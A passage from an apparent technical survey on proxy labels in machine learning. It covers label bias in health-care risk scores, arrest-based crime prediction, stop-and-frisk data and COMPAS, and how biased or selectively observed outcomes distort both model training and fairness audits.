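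The size of this limit depends on the inputs. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes), which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive for an advanced coding agent, because describing one outcome in full might take terabytes. But their formula counts only the bits needed to narrow all outcomes down to a safe one, which can be far fewer. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the groups remain independent.

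They also prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation will beat the uninformed starting point, provided that the policies that looked equally good at the start sometimes differ in true value. Their limited optimiser has the same exponential form as the policy above, so the covariance rule explains the result. If a proxy covaries positively with the goal at the start, a small enough b improves the true reward. The theorem does not identify the right strength, which is about 0.77 in the three-option example and cannot be calculated from the proxy alone.

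## Predicting the recorded outcome well and the real outcome badly

Better predictions of the label, Y, may or may not be better predictions of the true outcome, Y*, depending on why the two differ. In one well-documented case, a commercial algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and therefore underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

### Spending as a measure of need

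Large health systems in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Because places are expensive, the systems use software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest products of this type.

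They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was total medical spending in the following year. The programme automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

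The algorithm looked fair when measured against its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

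The two findings fit together because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for the insured, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce its use. Whatever the causes, a perfect prediction of spending would have reproduced the gap in spending.

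### Changing the label

To estimate how many Black patients the programme missed, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a trained model would have to predict.

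In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label by training three models that differed only in the label they used. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated at highest risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected group |
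|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients' share of costs fell by about a quarter, and their share of chronic illness rose by about two-fifths. All three labels would have seemed defensible in advance, since costs and illness are highly correlated.

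Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Among them, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the features or the training process.

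The number of recorded chronic conditions is also a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record, so the count probably misses more illness among people who see doctors less. The programme aims to help the patients who would benefit most. These may not be the sickest patients, although health systems assume they are. The laboratory results ease the concern about undiagnosed illness, but they don't show whether the sickest patients would benefit most.

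*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) finds a similar effect of the label, using a metric based on how readily an algorithm learns from each group's data. Among patients with the highest predicted costs, the metric differed significantly between Black and white patients. The difference in the high-risk group disappeared when the algorithm predicted chronic conditions instead, although differences remained among lower-risk patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) found no studies of whether four other popular risk models (LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and ACG) affect racial or socio-economic groups differently.

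*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that mismeasured proxies are a distinct source of racial bias and are harder to detect than other sources. For example, only a comparison with a different outcome exposed the hospital algorithm's bias.

### When an extra feature does harm

A designer who has no better label can still choose the model's features. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is a proxy. Designers are commonly advised to include them all, on the grounds that a model will ignore useless information.

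Suppose a model uses features X, and the designer is considering an additional feature Z. With unlimited data, the smaller model predicts m_X = E[Y | X] and the larger one predicts m_XZ = E[Y | X, Z]. Both learn from the proxy. To compare their errors on the goal, write D = m_XZ − m_X for the change that Z makes to a prediction. Then

(m_XZ − Y*)² = (m_X − Y*)² + 2D(m_X − Y*) + D².

Now take averages. Among people with the same X, the changes D average to zero, because the smaller model's prediction is the average of the larger model's. The product D·m_X therefore disappears, the average of D² is the variance of the larger prediction given X, and the average of D·Y* is its covariance with the goal given X. This leaves

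E[(m_XZ − Y*)²] − E[(m_X − Y*)²] = E[Var(m_XZ | X)] − 2E[Cov(m_XZ, Y* | X)].

If this difference is positive, the extra feature makes predictions of the goal worse. The variance cannot be negative, so the difference is positive whenever Z changes the predictions and the average covariance is zero or negative. This is the condition in the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. It means that among people whose other features are the same, Z moves predictions in the wrong direction or in no useful direction.

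The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The difference is also positive when the covariance is positive but less than half the variance. This is easiest to see for a single feature to which the larger model gives a constant weight c. Let b be the weight that the feature would deserve for predicting Y*, that is, the average covariance of Z and Y* given X divided by the average variance of Z given X. The difference is then proportional to

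c² − 2bc = c(c − 2b).

When c is positive, including the feature does harm if c is more than twice b. So a weight can have the right sign but be so large that omitting the feature would be better. Measuring the error against Y instead makes b equal to c, so the difference is −c² times the variance of Z and the larger model always looks better.

In the earlier lender example, half of each group actually repays, but the records show 50% for group A and 30% for group B. A model with no features predicts the recorded average, 44%, for everyone. If the lender adds group membership, the model predicts 50% for group A and 30% for group B. This lowers its mean squared error on the recorded outcomes from 0.246 to 0.238 but raises it on the true outcomes from 0.254 to 0.262.

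### Neighbourhoods and past arrests

In the paper's main example, a court predicts crime from arrest records, although police make more arrests for the same conduct in some neighbourhoods than in others. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with five variables: the intensity of policing in the neighbourhood, past and future behaviour, and past and future arrests. Arrests in each period depend on behaviour in that period, policing and chance. Higher values of behaviour mean more offending, and every variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

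The smaller model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and the larger one also uses the neighbourhood. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, but police detect half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a tenth in the second's. The arrests then suggest about six offences by the first person and about thirty by the second. The first person has probably offended less and, if habits persist, will probably offend less in future. But that person is more likely to be arrested again, so the larger model, which is trained on arrests, raises their risk score when it should lower it.

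Past arrests are a collider, a variable with two separate causes, in this case policing and behaviour. The two may be unrelated in the whole population, but they become negatively related among people with the same arrest record, because the more heavily someone is policed, the less criminal behaviour it takes to produce that record. The smaller model avoids the worst of this error but still learns from arrests.

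The result depends on β, the strength of the real link between heavily policed neighbourhoods and offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set the model's other three parameters to 0.4 in their simulation. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from their covariance formulas.

| β | Error on arrests, without neighbourhood | Error on arrests, with neighbourhood | Error on behaviour, without neighbourhood | Error on behaviour, with neighbourhood |
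|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1. At β = 0, the larger model has a higher error than that when predicting behaviour, even though it is clearly better at predicting arrests. It also ranks people badly, with a correlation of 0.03 between its predictions and future behaviour, compared with 0.16 for the smaller model.

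At β = 0.2, the neighbourhood is a sign of higher risk even among people with the same arrest record, so the theorem's condition fails. The smaller model still predicts better, because the larger one gives the neighbourhood more than four times the correct weight. With these parameters, the condition holds only up to a β of about 0.09, while the smaller model has the lower squared error up to about 0.38. If the court needs only a ranking of defendants, including the neighbourhood starts to help at a lower β, about 0.28.

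### Two case studies

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their smaller model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The larger one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows which defendants committed further crimes, the researchers simulated this outcome. They gave each person a probability of offending of

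1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ·Z,

with Z = 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this is 43% outside such a district. Inside one, it is 31% if ρ = −0.5 and 55% if ρ = 0.5.

The smaller model was better at telling future offenders from others when ρ was negative, and the larger one was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The real arrest data cannot show which case applies. The study's conclusion about how to build a model therefore depends on ρ, and the study provides no evidence about whether people in heavily policed districts offend more or less.

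For the health-care study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. Because the data included measures of illness as well as cost, the researchers did not have to simulate patients' needs. The released records are synthetic to protect privacy, but were built to approximate the statistical relationships in the originals. The researchers trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the other used only the 128 features on current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

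The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and selected more Black patients. A model can predict spending from past spending without learning much about health, so removing the cost history forces it to rely on signs of illness. But the comparison removed 22 features at once, including age and sex as well as costs, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

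### When more information does help

The usual advice holds if the label differs from the goal only by independent noise. Suppose Y = Y* + S, where S is independent of the features. The larger model then learns E[Y* | X, Z] plus a constant, which is the best prediction of Y* apart from a uniform shift. The covariance in the formula equals the variance, so the difference is −E[Var(m_XZ | X)], and an extra feature never makes the prediction of Y* worse.

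A yes-or-no label cannot have noise of exactly this form, but random recording errors have a similar effect. If clerks reverse 10% of labels regardless of the person or the outcome, a feature's weight shrinks to 80% of its correct value, which is still below twice that value, so the feature remains useful. Errors are dangerous when they vary with the features, as they do when police attention varies by neighbourhood.

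Even then, leaving the feature out is seldom the best choice. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes modelling how the true outcome produces the recorded one. In the arrest example with β = 0, someone who knew the whole process would give the neighbourhood a small negative weight. This would reduce the error on behaviour to 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the model without the neighbourhood.

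Mikhaeil and colleagues also apply the approach to diabetes, where people without insurance often go undiagnosed. They assume that an uninsured person needs more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and they take the size of the difference from public health research. The method depends on such outside knowledge because the recorded labels alone do not determine all the model's parameters. Where that knowledge is weak, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying the uncertain parameters to see how much the predictions change. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a sample too small to train on but large enough to compare sets of features.

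### Biased decisions with accurate labels

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that prejudice in the data can lead a model to favor the group the prejudice was against. They assume that the label is accurate wherever it exists, and that prejudice affects only which people have one. In the hospital data, by contrast, every patient had a label, but the label misrepresented need.

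In one example, police officers search a pedestrian for contraband if the chance of finding it seems high enough, and they require a lower chance for Black pedestrians. They also notice behaviour that the data doesn't record. An algorithm then learns from the searches how likely people are to carry contraband.

Suppose 100 Black pedestrians look identical in the data, but officers can tell them apart. Fifty have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, thirty have a 20% chance, and twenty have a 50% chance, so the true average is 18.5%. The table shows what an algorithm would learn under increasingly biased policing.

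| Officers search anyone with a chance of at least | Prediction from searched people only | Prediction with "was searched" as the label | Prediction with "contraband found" as the label and unsearched people counted as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| 0% | 18.5% | 100% | 18.5% |

In the second column, more prejudice leads to a lower predicted risk, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. When officers search only the most suspicious people in a group, the group's predicted risk is high. More prejudiced officers search the group on weaker suspicion. This adds people with a smaller chance of carrying contraband, which can only reduce the average. The effect requires officers to have information that the data lack. If they had only the algorithm's data, searching on weaker suspicion would not change the prediction for people with the same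 recorded characteristics.

The last two columns show the familiar pattern of more prejudice leading to a higher predicted risk. Both use a label that is filled in for everyone and depends on the officers' decisions as well as on who carries contraband. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software often use past hiring decisions as the label. They also note that counting missing outcomes as zero is common in some medical applications, citing *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017).

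Bias reversal also occurs when prejudice reduces the number of labels. If a manager prejudiced against Black applicants hires only the exceptional ones, an algorithm trained on employees' performance will overestimate Black applicants in general, so its predictions become less accurate as they become more favourable. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares this algorithm with one that inherits the prejudice, and concludes that a firm does better with bias reversal unless the prejudice exceeds a certain level.

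Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover over four million stops and 350,000 searches. They withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the algorithm and simulated different degrees of bias by discarding the results of some searches. As the bias against Black pedestrians increased, the model trained on searched people placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models with the other two labels placed more there.

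The simulation confirms the mechanism, but its bias was artificial and it assumed officers recorded contraband honestly. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones, the label is wrong as well, and the theorem no longer applies. Bias reversal is also less certain when the algorithm cannot use race. The reversal persists if race can be fully inferred from the other features, but if it can be only partly inferred, more prejudice can move the gap between the groups' average predictions in either direction.

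## Measuring discrimination with a biased label

An auditor checks whether a rule treats two groups alike by comparing its error rates in each group, which requires an outcome for every person. A biased label can therefore distort the audit as well as the training, either by making a fair rule look unfair or by hiding real discrimination.

### One rule, three sets of records

Of 1,000 group B applicants in the earlier lender example, 500 would repay. The best rule approves 400 of them and 100 of the other 500, so its true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.2. Both rates are the same in group A, where the records are accurate, so the rule doesn't discriminate by any of the criteria introduced so far.

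The records turn 200 of group B's good outcomes into bad ones. What an auditor measures depends on which 200 they are.

| Group B | True value | 200 losses at random | Losses include all 100 refused good borrowers | All losses among approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
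| Share of approved people with a good outcome | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of correct decisions | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Random losses remove 160 of the 400 approved good borrowers and 40 of the 100 refused ones. The records still show 240 approved and 60 refused, so the measured true positive rate stays at 240/300, or 0.8. The 200 lost borrowers count as bad, and 160 of them were approved, so the measured false positive rate is 260/700, or about 0.37. An audit for equal opportunity correctly finds no gap between the groups, but an audit for equalized odds finds a gap of 0.17 in false positive rates that doesn't exist.

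Losses can also depend on traits that the rule penalises. Suppose the clerks record late payers as defaulters, and the rule marks down applicants with a history of late payment. The losses then fall mostly on good borrowers whom the rule refused. If the losses include all 100 of those borrowers, the rule has approved every good borrower left in the records. Its measured true positive rate is then 1.0, and it appears to favour group B by 20 percentage points. A much harsher rule that refused 200 of the 500 good borrowers would also have a measured rate of 1.0 if the records lost exactly those 200.

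The approval rate is the same in every column because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Label bias therefore can't affect a measurement of demographic parity, although errors in the group variable can. For the same reason, demographic parity doesn't measure whether the lender approved the right people.

### When the measured rates are correct

Within one group, let t be the true positive rate. Let e₁ be the share of good outcomes that the records lose among approved people, and e₀ the share they lose among refused people. Then

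measured true positive rate = t(1 − e₁) / [t(1 − e₁) + (1 − t)(1 − e₀)].

If e₁ = e₀, the losses cancel and the measured rate equals t, however many outcomes are missing. The measured rate is too high if the records lose more good outcomes among refused people, and too low if they lose more among approved people.

The effect of recording errors therefore depends on whether they are related to the decision among people with the same true outcome. They can be related even if the clerk who records the outcome never sees the decision. The decision depends on the applicant's features, and errors that depend on the same features, as with late payment, will usually be related to it. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fragility of Fairness* that the true positive rate computed from the records is correct if there is no such relation and the errors go in only one direction.

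Statisticians call an error differential when its rate varies between groups. That alone doesn't bias a comparison of true positive rates. If group B loses 40% of its positive labels and group A loses none, both rates are still correct as long as the losses are random within each group.

The false positive rate has no such protection. Let f be its true value, π the share of people with a good outcome and e the share of good outcomes lost at random. The people recorded as bad are then a mixture of truly bad people, whom the rule approves at rate f, and lost good people, whom it approves at rate t:

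measured false positive rate = [(1 − π)f + πet] / [(1 − π) + πe].

For group B this is (0.10 + 0.16)/0.70, or 0.37. Any useful rule approves good borrowers more often than bad ones, so the measured false positive rate is too high. If the only errors are bad outcomes recorded as good, the measured false positive rate is correct and the true positive rate is wrong.

Errors in both directions distort both rates. If the clerks also recorded 10% of group B's bad outcomes as good, again at random, the records would show 350 good borrowers, of whom the lender approved 250. The measured true positive rate would fall to 0.71. An audit would then find a gap in equal opportunity even though the clerks' mistakes were unrelated to the lender's decisions.

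### Working back from the records

An auditor knows the measured rates and wants the true ones. Suppose the records miss good outcomes but never invent them. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the group recorded as good and bad, α the share whose good outcome is hidden, and s the approval rate among those hidden people. Adding them back to the good borrowers and removing them from the bad ones gives

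true TPR = (p₁ · measured TPR + αs) / (p₁ + α)

true FPR = (p₀ · measured FPR − αs) / (p₀ − α),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The auditor may have some idea of α but seldom knows s. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive the full range of true rates that fit the records for a given α. For the lender's records with random losses, the ranges are as follows.

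| Share of group B with a hidden good outcome | Possible true positive rate | Possible false positive rate | False positive rate if losses are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.52 | 0.20 |

Even an auditor who knew that exactly 200 good outcomes were missing could not tell whether the true positive rate was 0.48 or 0.88. Assuming that the outcomes were lost at random would determine both rates, but the records contain no evidence for that assumption.

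Fogliato and colleagues apply their analysis to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the score had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. A positive decision is a high-risk rating, and the label records rearrest instead of reoffending. Hidden reoffenders, whom the police never catch, correspond to the lost repayments in the lender example.

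Critics of ProPublica replied that such gaps may reflect different rates of rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if both groups reoffended equally often and the rearrest rates differed only because some white reoffenders escaped arrest. Those reoffenders would have to make up about 12% of white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues assume no false arrests and accurate records for Black defendants, but they also show how to drop both assumptions.

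For white defendants, the measured false positive rate is 23% and the measured true positive rate is 52%. The formulas show that the gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden white reoffenders as high-risk, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if it rated more than 52% of them as high-risk. These conditions cannot both hold, and if the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps are wider than ProPublica measured. Equal rates of offending would therefore not eliminate the disparities.

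Defenders of COMPAS preferred to test calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same rate of the outcome whatever their group. COMPAS passes this test for rearrest. But it would fail for reoffending if 20 white defendants, all at score level 8, had reoffended without being rearrested. If at most about a tenth of the white reoffenders at each level escaped rearrest, 30 would be enough. These are worst cases, chosen to reach statistical significance with as few people as possible, and a significant difference can still be small.

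Hidden outcomes can also explain an apparent bias. A score that Fogliato's team built from Pennsylvania sentencing data overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. But the score would be calibrated for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and were suitably distributed across the score levels. In that case, correcting the apparent bias could make the predictions of reoffending worse.

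Such figures are more plausible for some crimes than for others. The evidence that police treat groups differently is strongest for drug offences. In US surveys, white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that differences in policing matter much less there.

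### Missing outcomes and outcomes that the decision changes

Records can mislead an auditor even if every entry is accurate. Guerdan and colleagues separate the possible causes with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are the recorded features X, information Z that only the human decision-maker sees, the decision D, the true outcome Y* and the recorded outcome Y. Three problems are easy to confuse:

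- Measurement error affects the link between Y* and Y. The borrower repays, and the file shows a default.
- Selective labels arise because Y is visible only after certain decisions. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.
- Intervention effects run from D to the outcomes. The borrower would have repaid an ordinary loan but defaults because the lender charged a high interest rate.

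Measurement error, missing outcomes and intervention effects need different remedies. Checking a sample of files against bank statements can reveal measurement error, but no file contains a refused applicant's outcome. Accounting for intervention effects requires estimating what would have happened under another decision. A decision can move the goal and the proxy in opposite directions. For example, enrolling a patient in a care programme may improve their health but raise their medical costs.

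Selection bias and confounding make selective labels and intervention effects harder to handle. Selection bias arises because past decisions depended on the features, so the people with known outcomes differ from the rest. If the decisions also depended on Z, and Z affects the outcome, there is also confounding, and adjusting for the recorded features cannot fully remove the difference. A loan officer who approves only the applicants who are most convincing in person creates both problems.

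### Outcomes seen only for the accepted

Suppose the lender's records are accurate but cover only approved applicants. In group B, the records show 400 good borrowers and 100 bad ones. Every good borrower in the records was approved, so the measured true positive rate is 400/400, or 1.0. The rate is also 1.0 in group A, and it would be 1.0 in both groups under any other rule that approves at least one good borrower in each. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, conclude that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero and gives no information about the true gap.

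They prove a similar result for two other measures, the gap between groups in the share of people with a good outcome and the gap in the share of correct decisions. For these, a zero gap among accepted people doesn't imply a zero gap in the population. A lender could accept equally reliable borrowers from both groups but refuse many more applicants who would have repaid from one group than from the other, and its data wouldn't show this.

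Without assumptions about the 500 refused applicants in group B, the true positive rate could be anything from 400/900, or 0.44, to 1.0. The usual way to narrow the range is to predict the missing outcomes. In truth, 20% of the refused applicants would repay. If a model predicts 30%, the imputed data contain 550 good borrowers and the rule's true positive rate appears to be 400/550, or 0.73. If it predicts 10%, the data contain 450 good borrowers and the rate appears to be 400/450, or 0.89, so underestimating repayment makes the refusals look fairer than they are.

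Valdrighi's team gives an exact expression for this distortion. For the share of people with a good outcome,

imputed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average of the predicted outcome minus the true one among its refused members. The subscripts mark the two groups. The true gap is therefore at most ω if the imputed gap and the term in brackets are each at most ω/2. But an algorithm that reduces only the imputed gap may do so through the prediction errors, without making its decisions any fairer.

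ε is hard to measure because it depends on the refused applicants' unknown outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people whom earlier versions of the policy accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the applicants refused now. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, so their algorithm rewards exploration. In partly simulated environments, its fairness and performance were comparable to those of a system with access to all the true outcomes. The method assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features and group, not on the loan officer's private impressions.

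Even without predicting the missing outcomes, an auditor can sometimes show that a rule is needlessly unfair. In the preliminary draft *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study rules that can't be improved on one of three measures without getting worse on another. The measures are accuracy in each of two groups and the size of the gap between the groups. When fairness is measured by demographic parity, they test whether a current rule could belong to this set under any possible values of the missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

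For other measures, Liu and colleagues assume that people with known outcomes are no different from people with the same features whose outcomes are unknown. The data then determine the whole set of undominated rules. A loan officer's private information would violate this assumption too. Applications to real data are still to come.

Label bias and selective labels often occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university that wants to admit students with high potential but sees only grades, which may be biased, and only for the students it admitted. Weighting those students to represent all applicants corrects for selection, but it estimates the grades all applicants would have received, so any bias in the grades remains.

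### Testing several biases at once

Fawkes and Andrews's team developed a general method for finding how far such problems could change a fairness measure. Besides the data, an analyst supplies a causal diagram of the suspected bias, a limit on its size and any further assumptions. For label bias, the limit is the largest share of people whose recorded outcome may be wrong. For selection bias, it is the share of the population missing from the data, and for a policy such as setting interest rates, it is the policy's average effect on the outcome.

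The computation treats the unknown facts as variables. In the lender's case, each person in a group has a decision, a true outcome and a recorded outcome, which makes eight possible combinations. The data fix the totals for the four combinations of decision and recorded outcome, but not how each total divides between truly good and truly bad borrowers. A solver finds the largest and smallest gaps between groups that any division could produce within the limit and the assumptions. It splits the possible divisions into regions and discards any that cannot contain an extreme value. If it stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid. Repeating the search with higher limits shows how much bias would make the measure uninformative.

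The method reproduces the COMPAS bounds of Fogliato's team. If analysts assume that recording errors are unrelated to features other than the group, the method narrows the range for the false negative rate to a single value. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption creates false confidence, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

They also examined standard fairness datasets connected to real decisions. All of them had at least one of the three problems (a proxy label, selection, or a policy that affects the outcome), and about 60% had all three. One test used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds, if 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, the upper bound on the gap rose to its maximum possible value,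 so the data could no longer rule out the worst possible violation.

Such a low error rate can do this because the errors may all fall on a small set of people. Women make up about 32% of the Adult data and about 11% of them earn over $50,000, so high-earning women are only 3.6% of the records. If the groups are men and women, errors in 5% of the labels could affect every high-earning woman. The bound shows only that this is possible.

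In another experiment, the researchers trained three types of classifier to satisfy different fairness criteria on 14 datasets. On average, demographic parity was the most robust to label bias. Comparisons of false positive or false negative rates were less robust, and equalized odds was less robust still because it takes the larger of those two gaps. Criteria based on the share of good outcomes among people with the same decision were the least robust. The lender example shows the same weakness, since random losses leave the true positive rate at 0.80 but reduce the share of approved people with a good outcome from 0.80 to 0.48.

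### Label bias in training

The analyses so far take the rule as given. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how biased labels change the rules that models learn. In seven datasets, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's good labels to bad ones in the training data but not in the test data. The models had no fairness constraints. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether.

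They also measured how well the other features predict group membership. Their score is the probability that a model, given one random member of each group, correctly identifies which is which, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the model is always right. The last four columns of the table give the difference in true positive rates between the groups.

| Dataset and group | How well features reveal the group | No added bias | 20% of good labels changed | All good labels changed | Group absent from training |
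|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

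Biased labels did far more harm than leaving people out of the training data. Changing a fifth of the good labels in the Adult data widened the gap between groups as much as removing every woman from the training set. The effect was largest where the features reveal the group, because a model can then learn to lower its predictions for that group alone. When the features reveal little about the group, the model lowers its predictions for similar people in both groups. In the employment data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well, so biased labels can do harm even when the gap is small.

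Differences between datasets could have other causes, so Ceccon's team also removed the most revealing features one at a time from the Adult and employment data. As the remaining features became less revealing, biased labels widened the gap less. This supports the explanation, although removing features also removes information about the outcome.

Ceccon and colleagues also found that, with 20% of the good labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training often produced a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs, so the evidence is weak, and they warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. Their test labels are the datasets' original ones, which for COMPAS record rearrest, so the experiments measure the effect of added bias and not the total distance from the truth.

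An auditor with only biased data cannot repeat this comparison, because the same errors affect the training and test labels. The researchers therefore propose a "data bias profile", which combines three measures: the difference in group size, how well the features predict group membership, and how much better a model separates good from bad outcomes in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. The third measure is meant to detect label bias. In nearly every dataset it rose as the researchers changed more labels, but it barely changed for COMPAS.

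The profile has no threshold for a worrying value, and the paper that introduced it concedes that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. A recorded repayment rate of 30% in group B could mean that half the group repays but clerks failed to record two-fifths of those repayments, or that only 30% of the group repays. Rateike and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming, as the lender example does, that the true outcome is equally common in both groups, but this assumption cannot be tested with the labels alone.

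## Fairness constraints enforced on biased labels

A fairness constraint checked on biased records can still lead a learner to the best rule for the true outcomes. It can also produce a worse rule than one learned without the constraint, and sometimes that rule is worse for the group the constraint was meant to protect.

### How unconstrained training goes wrong

In the earlier lender example, 80% of the people the best rule approves in group B would repay. The records lose 40% of the group's good outcomes, so only 48% of these people have a good outcome on record. A learner that counts errors on the records therefore does better by refusing them. In group B, the best rule has a recorded error of 0.32, compared with 0.30 for refusing everyone. With group A included, the recorded errors are 0.236 and 0.230.

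Unconstrained training therefore rejects everyone in group B. The true error in that group rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the total true error rises from 0.2 to 0.29. The error jumps once the records lose more than 37.5% of the good outcomes. Below that threshold, most of the people the best rule approves still have a good outcome on file, so training finds the best rule.

### When equal opportunity restores the best rule

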